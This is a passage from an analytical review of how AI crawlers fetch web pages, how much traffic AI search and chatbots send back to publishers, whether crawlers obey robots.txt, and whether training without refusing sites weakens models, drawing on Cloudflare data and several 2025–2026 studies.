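Anthropic's ratio was so high in early 2025 partly because its chatbot, Claude, had no web search and gave people few links to follow. Anthropic added search with clickable citations in March 2025 and opened it to all users by May. Between January and November 2026 the ratio fell about 98-fold, while Claude's share of referrals rose about 100-fold. The improvement therefore seems to come almost entirely from more visits rather than less crawling.

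This shows that, without a contract with publishers, a developer can return far more visits than before. But Anthropic's links came with a new product feature, much as Google's visits were a by-product of its list of results, and a later redesign could remove those links.

Perplexity's ratio of pages crawled to visits sent, by contrast, rose about 41-fold from January to November 2026. Its crawler's share of all requests by AI bots rose about nine-fold, so the rest of the increase must come from growth in AI crawling as a whole or from fewer recorded visits. The ratio for Mistral, a French developer, rose even more. In one week of June 2025, Mistral sent ten visits for every page it crawled. By July 2026 it was crawling 29,943 pages per visit, and from August to October Cloudflare recorded no visits from it.

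Google's ratio was the same in October 2026 as in January 2025, but Google may not have been sending as many readers, because the ratio also holds steady when crawling and visits fall together. It can improve while visits stay flat, if crawling drops. Belson and Rhea trace a 19.4% fall in Google's ratio in one week of June 2025 to a drop in Googlebot's crawling. A single month's figure is also weak evidence of a trend, because the ratio rose from 3.8 in January 2025 to 22.5 in April before falling to 5.4 in July.

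### Google still sends most of the visits

In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear put Google's share of referrals at about 88% in mid-2026. SEOmator's figures for October, which cover the services Cloudflare tracks, are 91.2% for Google, 2.8% for Bing, 0.40% for Claude and 0.17% for ChatGPT. Google therefore sent about 160 times as many visits as Claude and ChatGPT combined.

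A better ratio for an AI developer therefore does little to replace lost search visits. The shares also help explain why almost no news publishers refuse Bing or Google.

### What the crawlers come for

Weiss and colleagues at Cloudflare report that 52% of crawler requests were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-use crawlers made up more than 36%. These figures seem to conflict with an earlier post in which Cloudflare put training at 79% of AI crawling in July 2025 and 72% a year before.

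This is probably because the two posts divide by different totals. The 2025 post sorted AI crawling into training, search and user actions, with no mixed-use class. Without mixed-use crawlers, training accounts for about 81% of the 2026 figures (52 / 64), close to the 79% in 2025. So training has probably grown a lot relative to all crawling, but much less relative to other purely AI crawling.

SEOmator's series for 2026 shows the share of AI-bot requests by purpose:

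| Purpose | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 43.9% | 43.8% |
| Mixed use | 50.9% | 39.2% |
| Search and answering | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| Action for a user | 2.2% | 3.9% |

Training's share was about the same at the start and end of the period, with a peak of 50.7% in July. The share for search and answering more than quadrupled. Weiss and colleagues, who look at crawlers more broadly, report that pure search crawling has a small and declining share.

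The growth in crawling to answer users' questions could strengthen publishers' position, because a developer that needs current pages loses more when a publisher refuses access. But frequent crawling alone is poor evidence that stored copies go out of date. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Cloudflare has argued that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate re-fetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. A developer could give up some of the return visits that publishers see without losing anything.

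### Why the ratio can mislead

The ratio combines crawling for training with crawling for search. Training crawls produce no links back to sites, so a company that trains heavily will have a high ratio even if its search product sends sites many readers. Meta runs one of the largest AI crawlers but has no product that refers readers to sites. Sites can fairly complain about its crawling, but they would learn as much from a count of the pages it takes as from the ratio.

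Hidden referrers cause a larger error. Belson and Rhea say that visits from Claude's own app carry no referrer, and that the same is probably true of other apps. Their ratios may therefore be too high, they say, by an unknown amount. PPC Land concludes that a published ratio is an upper limit, but that holds only if Cloudflare has counted all of a company's crawling. If some of it happens under another name, the true ratio could be higher.

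In October 2026, a change in referrers raised OpenAI's crawl-to-referral ratio. ChatGPT also tags the addresses of its links, so SEOmator could recognise visits to its own site with or without a referrer. In the week of 13 September, 149 of 274 tagged visits carried a ChatGPT referrer, compared with 3 of 601 in the week of 18 October. Over roughly the same period, Cloudflare's weekly ratio for OpenAI rose from 361 to 1,995. Anyone relying on the referrer would have thought ChatGPT had nearly stopped sending readers to SEOmator's site, when it was sending more. One site can't show how far this was true elsewhere, but Cloudflare's figures for ChatGPT's referrals dropped at the same time.

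The ratio also varies widely between sites. In Cloudflare's breakdown by industry, Anthropic's ratio was 2,500 for news sites and 8,800 for computer and electronics sites, both well below its overall ratio at the time. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports an Anthropic ratio of 35,000 for a donor database with 1.5 million pages, far above the Cloudflare figure of about 3,000 that the site's owner quotes. Crawlers can fetch a great many pages from a huge site that few people search for, but AI answers rarely have occasion to link to it.

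Even the figure of 3,000 depends on the dates chosen, since Radar's figure for the whole of July 2026 was 1,913. *Everyone Is Quoting The Same Number And Getting Different Answers* (Forrester, 2026) found published versions of one metric that differed by a factor of 30, even though the metric came from one publisher with a fully documented method. Forrester suggests asking what period a figure covers, what it groups together, and where data collection stopped. He sells measurements of this kind, but the questions are sound.

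There are now also several methods of counting visits. Since July 2026 Cloudflare has offered customers a dashboard that counts them by the tags in links instead of by referrers, and Microsoft has its own version in Clarity, a traffic analysis tool. PPC Land points out that figures from different methods can't be compared. It also notes that the ratios Cloudflare's chief executive has given in interviews don't fully match those on Radar, and that the company has never explained the gap.

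### Fetches and visits on one site

*Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) avoids some of these problems by studying a single kind of crawling on a single site. Watanabe and Nakayashiki co-founded Glasp, which runs a site with one page for each of many YouTube videos. Some pages carry an article based on the video, and others are nearly empty. From 27 October to 23 November 2026, they recorded ChatGPT's fetches for users and the visits that came from ChatGPT, identifying those visits by referrer or link tag.

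Watanabe and Nakayashiki counted 0.81 visits for each fetch, or one visit for every 1.24 fetches. Cloudflare's ratio for OpenAI in October was 782 to 1. Both figures can be right because Watanabe and Nakayashiki exclude the crawlers that gather pages for training and for the search index, and they include visits that carry a tag but no referrer. The contrast gives site owners a good reason to judge agent fetchers separately from training crawlers.

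The 0.81 ratio doesn't measure the chance that a fetch leads to a visit, because only about a third of the visits from AI assistants went to pages that an assistant had fetched during the four weeks. Counting only those visits lowers the ratio to roughly 0.27. The site also stops many visitors with a test meant to keep bots out, and the count excludes those who didn't pass. The ratio was 0.31 on the first three days and 0.88 afterwards, and it is unclear whether traffic had changed or late data collection had lost some records.

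Assistants sent about 2.4 times as many visits to pages with an article as to nearly empty pages they also fetched. Other ways of measuring gave ratios between 1.7 and 2.7. Readers may have been more willing to click when there was something to read, but Glasp had chosen which pages got articles largely by demand, so the popular pages might have drawn more visits anyway. The logs are private, and AI models did most of the analysis and drafted the paper, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that AI systems almost never send visitors to the pages they read for users.

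### Do crawlers obey refusals?

A site can test whether crawlers obey robots.txt more directly than it can measure the value it gets from them, because a refused crawler should stay away from the pages that robots.txt closes to it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran such a test on their own institution's websites. They posted different versions of robots.txt in turn, ranging from a request to crawl slowly to a request to stay out, and used server logs to see how bots responded. Over 40 days they tracked 130 bots that identified themselves and many that didn't.

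The bots were less likely to comply with stricter robots.txt rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely read the file. A site owner may therefore be able to reduce crawling with robots.txt, but has less reason to rely on it to stop crawling entirely. The main results also concern bots that identified themselves. An operator that hides its crawler's identity has even less reason to respect a refusal, since the site can't easily hold it to account.

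Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Somesite I used to crawl* that AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt when their operators had promised to. This is better behaviour than Kim and colleagues found, but the results are compatible because Kim and colleagues looked at bots of all kinds, including many whose operators had promised nothing. The large developers' training crawlers are probably among the visitors most likely to honour a refusal, and the remaining problem lies more with smaller operators, agent fetchers and companies that collect pages for others.

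Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 professional artists. Many wanted to keep AI crawlers off their work, but more than half had never heard of robots.txt. Others knew about it but couldn't use it, because the company that hosted their portfolio didn't let them edit the file. So the fact that these artists, like many shopkeepers, didn't refuse crawling doesn't show that they consented to it. The researchers also tested network blocking by companies that handle traffic between a site and its visitors. This gave stronger protection than robots.txt, though it had gaps and few sites used it at the time.

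Newer records are harder to interpret. ScalePost, a company that measures how AI systems use publishers' pages, tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt.

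At 0.15% of a billion requests, robots.txt was requested 1.5 million times, or about 1,000 times per property per day across 50 properties and 30 days. The low percentage doesn't show neglect, because RFC 9309 normally lets a crawler reuse its copy of the file for up to 24 hours. A well-behaved crawler that fetches 10,000 pages a day might therefore request the file only once. Some crawlers may still never read it, and those that do may not obey it. Abu-Fadel rightly treats the number as context rather than as proof either way.

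A count of refused pages that crawlers fetched anyway is more informative. PPC Land reports that TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found in August 2026 that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. TollBit earns more if publishers decide that robots.txt is not enough. The finding also concerns programs that fetch pages to answer users' questions, and whether robots.txt applies to them is disputed. An operator can argue that fetching a page at a user's request is like a person opening it in a browser, which robots.txt was never meant to cover. The site's owner can reply that a browser shows the reader the site's advertising and appeals for donations, while an AI answer may not.

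Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, writes that AI bots disregarded a refusal by Bay City News, a small local news publisher in the San Francisco area, which then found a way to block them. The newsroom first had to detect the bots. Its usual tool, Google Analytics, counts a visit when a script runs in the visitor's browser, and many bots never run the script. Local News Matters, the organisation's site, describes independent outlets as "blind to the threat" for this reason, and says they also lack the bargaining power of publishers with licensing deals.

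When Bay City News began tracking AI bots, it found that people clicked through from chatbot summaries 0.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for Google search results. This gap is much smaller than one would expect from the crawl-to-refer ratios. But a website can't directly see how often a chatbot shows a summary of its pages, so the comparison depends on how one estimates that number. The newsroom describes deciding whether to block the bots as a prisoner's dilemma.

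More sites now block crawlers at the server. In SEOmator's November data, servers answered 13.0% of AI-bot requests with the code for "forbidden", up from 5.9% in January but down from 17.3% in October. This share can fall without sites lifting their blocks, because blocked crawlers may stop sending requests or the mix of crawlers may change. Blocked requests can also distort the crawl-to-refer ratio. Cloudflare counts any request that gets an HTML response, and an error page is often HTML, so a crawler that repeatedly requests pages from a site that blocks it could appear to be taking them.

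### What a site can and cannot see

A site owner can see from a full server log which pages a declared crawler fetched and when. To judge whether the crawler broke a rule, the owner also needs to know what robots.txt contained at the time and when the crawler last read it. A crawler that fetches a page an hour after a rule changed may still be using a copy of robots.txt from before the change.

The owner then has to check that the crawler belongs to the company it names. Network providers do this by comparing the address a request comes from with the addresses the company has published, or by checking a cryptographic signature. On the Glasp site, Cloudflare could not verify 0.4% of requests that used the name GPTBot and 2.1% of those that used ClaudeBot. It could verify none of the requests that used Perplexity-User, 99.1% of which came from networks not listed for Perplexity. Those requests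 may come from Perplexity's own systems running elsewhere or from other people using its name, and Watanabe and Nakayashiki could not tell which.

Requests can also fail verification for a harmless reason. About half of the requests naming ChatGPT-User were unverified, but nearly all of these matched a verified request, so they were probably second log entries for the same fetches. A site owner who took them for impostors would have greatly overestimated the deception. Crawlers that give no name are even harder to count. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler alongside its declared one. If operators do this, server records will understate how much they crawl and overstate how often they obey refusals.

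A server log doesn't record whether a developer trained a model on a page, kept a copy for later answers, or passed it to another company. With a mixed-use crawler, the site owner can't even tell why it fetched the page, a complaint Weiss and colleagues make about Googlebot.

An AI system can also use a page without leaving a new entry in the log. When people clicked links in assistants' answers to reach Glasp's video pages, about two thirds of the visits were to pages with no verified fetch by an assistant in the previous weeks of the study. The assistants may have found those links in a search index or relied on earlier fetches. Without the clicks, Glasp would not have known about those answers.

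Pages can also reach an AI system through other sources when a site blocks its crawler. The owner of Plagiarism Today had blocked OpenAI's crawler but found in July 2025 that ChatGPT was still reproducing his work. In *Why I’m Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* (2026), he guesses that the text came from other sources, probably including the Internet Archive, but he could not find out. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* reports that around 75% of the news sites that blocked AI bots from OpenAI or Google still appeared in AI citations.

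A citation does not prove that a crawler ignored a site's refusal. The AI system may have found the address through a permitted search crawler or through another site that described the article. A publisher that refuses only training crawlers may even want the citation. But these cases still weaken a publisher's threat to refuse crawling, as substitutes did in the crawling game.

Website owners therefore have much better evidence of what crawlers fetch than of how developers use it. They can see in their server logs when a named crawler fetches a forbidden page, and block it. If they suspect that a developer has used an old copy or bought the text elsewhere, their only evidence is usually the AI system's output. Any payment based on use would have to rely on the developer's own records.

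## How AI answers and crawler blocking change a site's traffic

A server log records the visits a site received, but not the visits it would have received if AI answers did not exist or if its owner had made a different choice about crawlers. Researchers have to estimate those by comparing the site with something else. Some comparisons measure the traffic a site loses because of AI answers, and others measure the traffic it loses by blocking AI crawlers. The second loss helps show whether a site's threat to block is believable.

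### How difference-in-differences works

Several of these studies use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. Suppose a site's daily visits fall from 1,000 to 800 after Google starts showing AI answers to its readers. Over the same weeks, a similar site whose readers don't yet see AI answers falls from 1,000 to 900. The first site would presumably have fallen to 900 without AI answers, so they reduced its visits by 100, or 11% of 900. Without the second site for comparison, we would have attributed the whole drop of 200 to AI answers.

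The method assumes that both sites would have changed in the same way without AI answers. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the two sites followed similar trends before AI answers appeared.

When the sites differ in size, "alike" can mean losing the same number of visits or the same share of them. Suppose the comparison site is small and falls from 100 visits to 90. If the large site would also have lost 10 visits without AI answers, it would have had 990, and AI answers reduced its traffic by 19%. If it would also have lost 10%, it would have had 900, and the reduction is again 11%.

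### Wikipedia after AI Overviews

This choice makes a large difference to one of the best-known estimates, from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). Google began testing AI Overviews in the US on 22 March 2024 and extended them to India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil on 15 August. Between those dates, readers of English Wikipedia were much more likely to see the summaries than readers of the Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese editions. The paper compares daily views of 52,262 English articles and their versions in those four languages in the 146 days before and after the test began.

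In the February 2026 version of the study, they conclude that AI Overviews cut traffic to the English articles by about 15%. The average daily views per article, calculated from the study's summary figures, were:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −17% |
| The other four languages | 153 | 133 | −14% |

English articles lost 242 daily views each and articles in other languages lost 21, a difference of about 221 views, or 15% of the English starting level. But the other languages had no AI Overviews and still lost 14% of their views, nearly as large a share as English did. If English articles had also lost 14%, they would have had about 1,261 views a day each instead of 1,216, and AI Overviews would account for a fall of only 3.5%.

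As a check on their main result, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use a model of proportional changes and get the same 3.5%. In another check, which gives popular articles more weight, the fall is 8%. They prefer to count views because publishers earn money by the view. That is a good reason to state the loss in views, but not a reason to expect that an article with 1,458 views would have lost only as many as one with 153.

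An October 2026 revision gives much lower figures than 15%. It reports that monthly visits from search engines fell by 5.45% in a comparison of English with German Wikipedia, and by 4.82% in a comparison of English with French. The 15% that people still quote is therefore probably too high.

The February version also compares topics, using the same kind of count. Traffic fell most for articles on culture (19.6%) and least for those on science and technology (7.4%). The order makes sense even if the estimated declines are too large, because a sentence or two can tell readers who acted in a film but can't explain how a vaccine works.

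Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a 15% fall in traffic across these articles would cost a publisher with advertising between $36 million and $102 million a year. At 3.5%, the loss would be less than a quarter of that. Wikipedia has no advertising, and it is unusual in other ways. It specialises in the facts that summaries supply well, but Google also cites it more than most sites.

### What people do when a summary appears

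Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, analyzes 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to have their browsing tracked. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

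These figures do not show how many clicks the summaries prevented, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "when did Rome fall" may have been less likely to visit a site than someone who types the name of a shop, even without a summary. Pew also had to repeat each search in April to check whether it produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page from the one Pew recorded.

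*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoids both problems with an experiment in which 1,065 people in the US installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them, chosen at random. For another 374, it deleted any AI Overview before they saw it and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

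| Searches | Clicks to other sites per search, summary shown | Clicks to other sites per search, summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

So a summary cut clicks to other sites by about 38%. In the second row, the extension had no summaries to remove, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance, which suggests that they were otherwise alike. Google produced summaries for about 42% of searches, so the 38% cut implies that AI Overviews reduced the participants' clicks from Google to other sites by roughly 16% overall.

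The loss of clicks came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. When Google placed the summary lower, people clicked just as often as when the extension removed it. But Google may use the lower position for different kinds of searches, so moving every summary down might not restore the clicks.

The experiment covers only people who take paid surveys and use desktop computers, but it is still the best evidence on how a summary affects a search because it randomly assigned who saw one. Its 38% estimate is also compatible with the much smaller estimates for Wikipedia, which are averages that include visits from searches without summaries and readers in countries where Google had not introduced them.

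### Google's reply

Google rejects the claim that its summaries have badly hurt websites. According to PPC Land, it said that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". In August 2025, Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people are happier with AI in search and are searching more than ever (Reid, 2025). She described the total number of clicks that Google sends to websites as "relatively stable year-over-year" and said that websites get slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier, meaning visits from people who don't quickly go back to the results.

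Google published no numbers with these claims. It also didn't explain what "relatively stable" means, as Pixel Envy's critical blog post *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* points out. Total clicks could hold steady even if summaries reduce clicks per search, as long as people search more often. Agarwal and Sen found no sign that summaries make people search more, though their two-week study may have been too short for habits to change.

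In a 2026 interview reported in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves. If so, the remaining visits should be longer on average, and fewer people should leave immediately. In a later summary of their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in either measure between people who saw AI summaries and people who didn't. They also give a slightly higher figure for the loss of clicks, 39.8%. Even a bounce click can earn a publisher money, because the page may show an advertisement before the reader leaves.

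The survey also gave little support to Google's claim that AI summaries make people happier with search. People who saw summaries rated their searches about the same as people who didn't. But the survey is weaker evidence than the click data, because participants who never noticed that the summaries were gone could hardly say whether they missed them.

### What ChatGPT does to search visits

Chatbots can reduce visits to websites by answering questions without sending people on and by replacing searches that would have sent them. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) measured both effects in the browsing records of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link to another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link from it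 in those ten months.

The two percentages describe what websites can expect from ChatGPT as people use it, but they don't measure the same activity. Many ChatGPT sessions are for tasks, such as drafting an email, that would never have led to a website. The records also miss visits that carry no referrer. Sites that depend on advertising get a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference and technical sites get a larger share.

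Households that started using ChatGPT searched a little more at first and then less. After 20 to 30 weeks, their weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average, relative to households that started later. These households chose when to start, so something else that changed in their lives at the same time could have contributed to the drop.

For a cleaner test, Shi and colleagues studied what happened after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Existing users who gained access did not search less overall, but those who had searched little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 36%. ChatGPT therefore seems to replace only some people's searches, perhaps because an answer can replace a search for product information but not one for a particular video.

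### What happened to newspapers that refused

A publisher that loses visits to AI answers may respond by blocking AI crawlers, but this could reduce its visits further. Zhao and Berman tested this on 30 large news publishers, including The New York Times, the BBC and TMZ, in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025). They have since revised the study substantially, and the results below come from the April 2026 version unless stated otherwise.

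The publishers began refusing AI crawlers in mid-2023, at different times. About 75% refused an OpenAI crawler at some point, and 24 of the 30 refused at least one AI crawler. In a wider set of 500 news sites, fewer than 60% did. Zhao and Berman used the staggered dates for a difference-in-differences comparison: when one publisher added its first rule against an AI crawler, they compared its visits with those of publishers that had not yet done so. They measured traffic with three sources:

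| Source | What it estimates | Change in the six weeks after refusal | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | All visits worldwide, possibly including some by bots | −7.4% | −14.1% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Visits worldwide, with bots filtered out | −6.9% | −14.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | Visits by a panel of US households on desktop computers | −6.5% | −15.0% to +2.1% |

The similar drops in the Semrush and Comscore figures suggest that human readers stayed away, as well as bots. The SimilarWeb drop alone would probably have meant only that fewer bots came. But the Comscore estimate is not statistically significant, and the Semrush one is significant only by a lenient standard. An alternative method puts the Comscore loss at about 2%. The agreement between the three sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three describe the same 30 publishers at the same dates.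 A news event that happened to hurt the publishers that had just blocked crawlers could therefore lower all three figures.

In the first version of the study, from December 2025, Zhao and Berman estimated a much larger loss of 23% of total traffic and 14% of human traffic. They used monthly visits, while the newer estimates use weekly visits and a shorter period. Following the publishers for longer doesn't reproduce the larger loss. The estimates stay below zero but stop being statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Readers may have come back, or there may have been too few publishers left to compare with, since only six of the 30 never refused AI crawlers.

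In the wider set of 500, the loss of traffic appears only among the largest sites. The Semrush estimate is −6.9% for the top 50, −3.4% for the next 50 and +1.6% for the remaining 400, and neither of the last two is statistically significant. For the 400 smaller sites, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 13%. So Zhao and Berman found no loss of traffic from blocking crawlers among small publishers, but they can't rule out one as large as the top 50's.

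### Could the loss be a coincidence?

Zhao and Berman ran three placebo tests, in which they assigned publishers false refusal dates and checked whether a loss appeared anyway. Each test used 50 random draws.

1. They gave the publishers that refused a random earlier date instead of the real one.
2. They gave random dates to publishers that never refused, and compared these publishers only with each other.
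3. They did the same, but added the other publishers' traffic from before their refusals to the comparison.

In the first and third tests, none of the 50 draws produced a loss as large as the real one. The second test was noisier because it had few publishers. Some of its draws were negative, but none was statistically significant. The loss is therefore unlikely to come from ordinary variation in news traffic.

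They also found no sign that publishers refused crawlers because their traffic was already falling. Of the 24 publishers that refused, 19 changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time, and the other five made only minor changes that did not affect search crawlers. However, a publisher may also tighten its paywall or change its marketing in the same month it refuses AI crawlers, and these checks can't rule that out because random dates don't reproduce the coincidence.

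The weakest part of the case is its explanation of why a publisher that blocks AI crawlers could lose readers. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI systems may mention the publisher less often, so that fewer people think of visiting it directly, or may show fewer links to it. They doubt that lost links explain much, because AI systems sent very few visits before May 2024. They find fewer mentions a more plausible explanation, partly because before then the publishers' direct visits fell while their search visits held steady.

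But the timing fits neither explanation well. A refusal in autumn 2023 did not remove a newspaper's articles from models that OpenAI had already trained, so ChatGPT should have kept mentioning the newspaper much as before. An effect that works through training should start small and grow as developers release newer models, but the estimated loss appears within six weeks. The loss would also be surprisingly large, since ChatGPT sends websites few visits even now, when far more people use it. A loss of a few percent is possible, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that refusing reduces traffic by 7%.

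### Fewer articles and richer pages

Publishers can also respond by changing what they publish. Zhao and Berman compared the page code of the 30 publishers and the 100 largest retail sites before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to the retailers, the publishers' pages gained about 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50% more code for advertising and tracking. Code that marks articles and sections fell by about 31%, though this result is less certain. Archived web addresses also show more new images and slightly fewer new articles.

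Publishers therefore do not seem to have used AI to flood their sites with text. They also did not reduce hiring of writers and editors more than hiring of other staff. The shift away from text resembles an assumption in Peyronnet's model, that publishers move from articles an engine can easily summarise to material it can't. Such a shift would make the open web less useful to AI developers even if no site refused them access.

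The link to AI is still uncertain. A redesign can change how a page's code marks articles without changing how many there are, and publishers may have added advertising because their income was falling for other reasons. Publishers that used more images that adapt to the reader's screen had somewhat better traffic, but the comparison covered 30 publishers and was not an experiment, so the more successful ones may simply have been able to afford better designers.

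### What has changed since May 2024

Zhao and Berman end their main analysis before May 2024 because Google launched AI Overviews for all US users that month, which would have made it hard to isolate the effect of blocking AI crawlers. Their estimate therefore describes a period when most people still found news through ordinary search results or by going directly to news sites.

Before May 2024, the 30 publishers were losing direct visits, but their visits from search held steady. Afterwards, both fell. In the December version of the study, news traffic fell by about 13% relative to large retail sites, starting in August 2024. Google also changed its ranking system that month, so the drop can't all be attributed to AI summaries.

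ChatGPT gained web search at the end of October 2024 and opened it to everyone in February 2025. By November 2026, according to a report cited by Shi and colleagues, OpenAI said that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google. A news site that blocks the crawler for ChatGPT's search index may now lose visits that it could hardly have received in 2023.

Zhao and Berman count a publisher as blocking AI crawlers from its first rule against any of them, whatever that crawler does. But a site owner can now block GPTBot, which collects training data, and still admit the crawler that supplies links in AI search. Blocking a training crawler may therefore reduce a site's traffic less than it did in 2023, while blocking an AI search crawler may reduce it more.

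### Whose refusal should a developer believe?

A threat to block is credible only if the site gains more from blocking than it loses. A large newspaper that refuses a training crawler can probably bear the loss even if the 7% estimate is right, because losing 7% of visits for 20 weeks amounts to less than 3% of a year's visits. Refusing does not bring back readers who get their news from AI answers, so the newspaper gains mostly from lower server costs and the chance to sell a licence. Zhao and Berman note that some publishers may accept a short-term loss to improve their bargaining position. Most large news sites have refused training crawlers, which should do more to persuade a developer that the threat is credible than any estimate of the sites' losses.

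Small sites can make the same threat, and would lose little or no measurable traffic by carrying it out, so a developer should believe them too. But it has less reason to care, because one small site's pages are a tiny part of what it collects. Few small sites can expect a licence in return.

Neither large nor small sites can make a strong threat against Google, because blocking Googlebot would lose them far more visits than the roughly 16% that AI Overviews seem to take. Opting out of only the summaries would lose them far fewer, because links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. But a publisher that opts out also gains little because, as Agarwal and Sen point out, a summary keeps readers from clicking whether or not it includes the publisher's work.

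## Effects on AI models and on the supply of open content

Site owners can bargain over access only if AI developers lose something when pages are missing. Their position is stronger if people publish less open content when they get nothing back, because developers would then run short of new pages too. Peyronnet assumes both in his model. Researchers have tested the first assumption by training AI models with and without the pages of sites that refuse crawlers. Most of the evidence on the second comes from online communities whose members used to answer questions that ChatGPT can now answer.

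### Training without the sites that refuse

Peyronnet cites an experiment on how refusals affect AI models, by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They started from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational pages taken from Common Crawl. They removed pages from sites whose robots.txt refused AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages Common Crawl had copied before the refusal. This took out 8% of the text.

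They then trained one model on the full collection and an otherwise identical one on what was left. Each had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and read 100 billion tokens. For a third model they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cost another 4% of the text. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Training text | Average of ten general tests | MMLU, a test of academic subjects | Questions based on New York Times articles |
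|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 32.0 | 28.9 |
| Without sites that refuse | 42.8 | 32.0 | 27.5 |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6 | 31.8 | 27.3 |

The refusals made no measurable difference to general knowledge. The model trained without the refused content has a slightly higher average only because of a single test, in which a model works out which of two things a sentence refers to. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points, but neither gap means much.

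One reason is that text from sites that refuse crawlers also appears on other sites. Documents that shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article were 0.354% of the full collection and still 0.267% of the filtered one. Some blogs had republished whole articles and other sites had quoted long passages, and a newspaper cannot refuse crawlers on those sites.

Fan and colleagues did find some losses. The model trained without the refusing sites was worse at facts that usually appear in tables or lists, and at spotting false statements written to mislead it. They also found a loss in medicine, using a method that takes less compute. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the refusing sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without one group of those sites added back. Adding medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central raised its score on biomedical research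 questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding back news sites, or maths and science sites, gave no consistent gain in those subjects.

A gain of about two points is weak evidence that refusals harm specialised fields, and the gain did not appear consistently in a shorter training run. The medical sites also supplied about ten billion tokens, ten times as many as the news sites, so medicine may stand out partly because there was more text to lose.

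### Small models have little to lose

A model with 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards and learns few rare facts from any collection, so it has few to lose when pages disappear. All three models scored about 32% on MMLU, where questions have four options and guessing scores 25%. On a commonsense test with five options, the first two scored 20.8% and 20.2%, about what guessing would give.

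Fan and colleagues acknowledge that refusals may affect larger models differently. The results on questions about New York Times articles suggest that the difference could be large. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had also written the questions, answered 91.7% of them without seeing the articles.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes much larger models, also trained without pages from refusing sites. The Swiss project Apertus released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Excluding sites that were refusing as of January 2025 removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

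| Model | General language tests | Factual knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 67.3 | 66.7 |

The larger Apertus model matches Meta's in general language but falls almost eight points behind in factual knowledge. The smaller Apertus model beat its Llama counterpart despite missing the same pages. The missing pages could still explain the larger model's gap if only large models have the capacity to absorb rare facts. But Apertus also spent about 40% of its training text on languages other than English and differed from Llama in many other ways. Nobody trained an otherwise identical version of Apertus with the missing pages included, so the table can't show how much the refusals hurt performance. It does show that a developer could respect them, even retroactively, and still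 build a competitive open model in 2025.

### Text that is harder to replace

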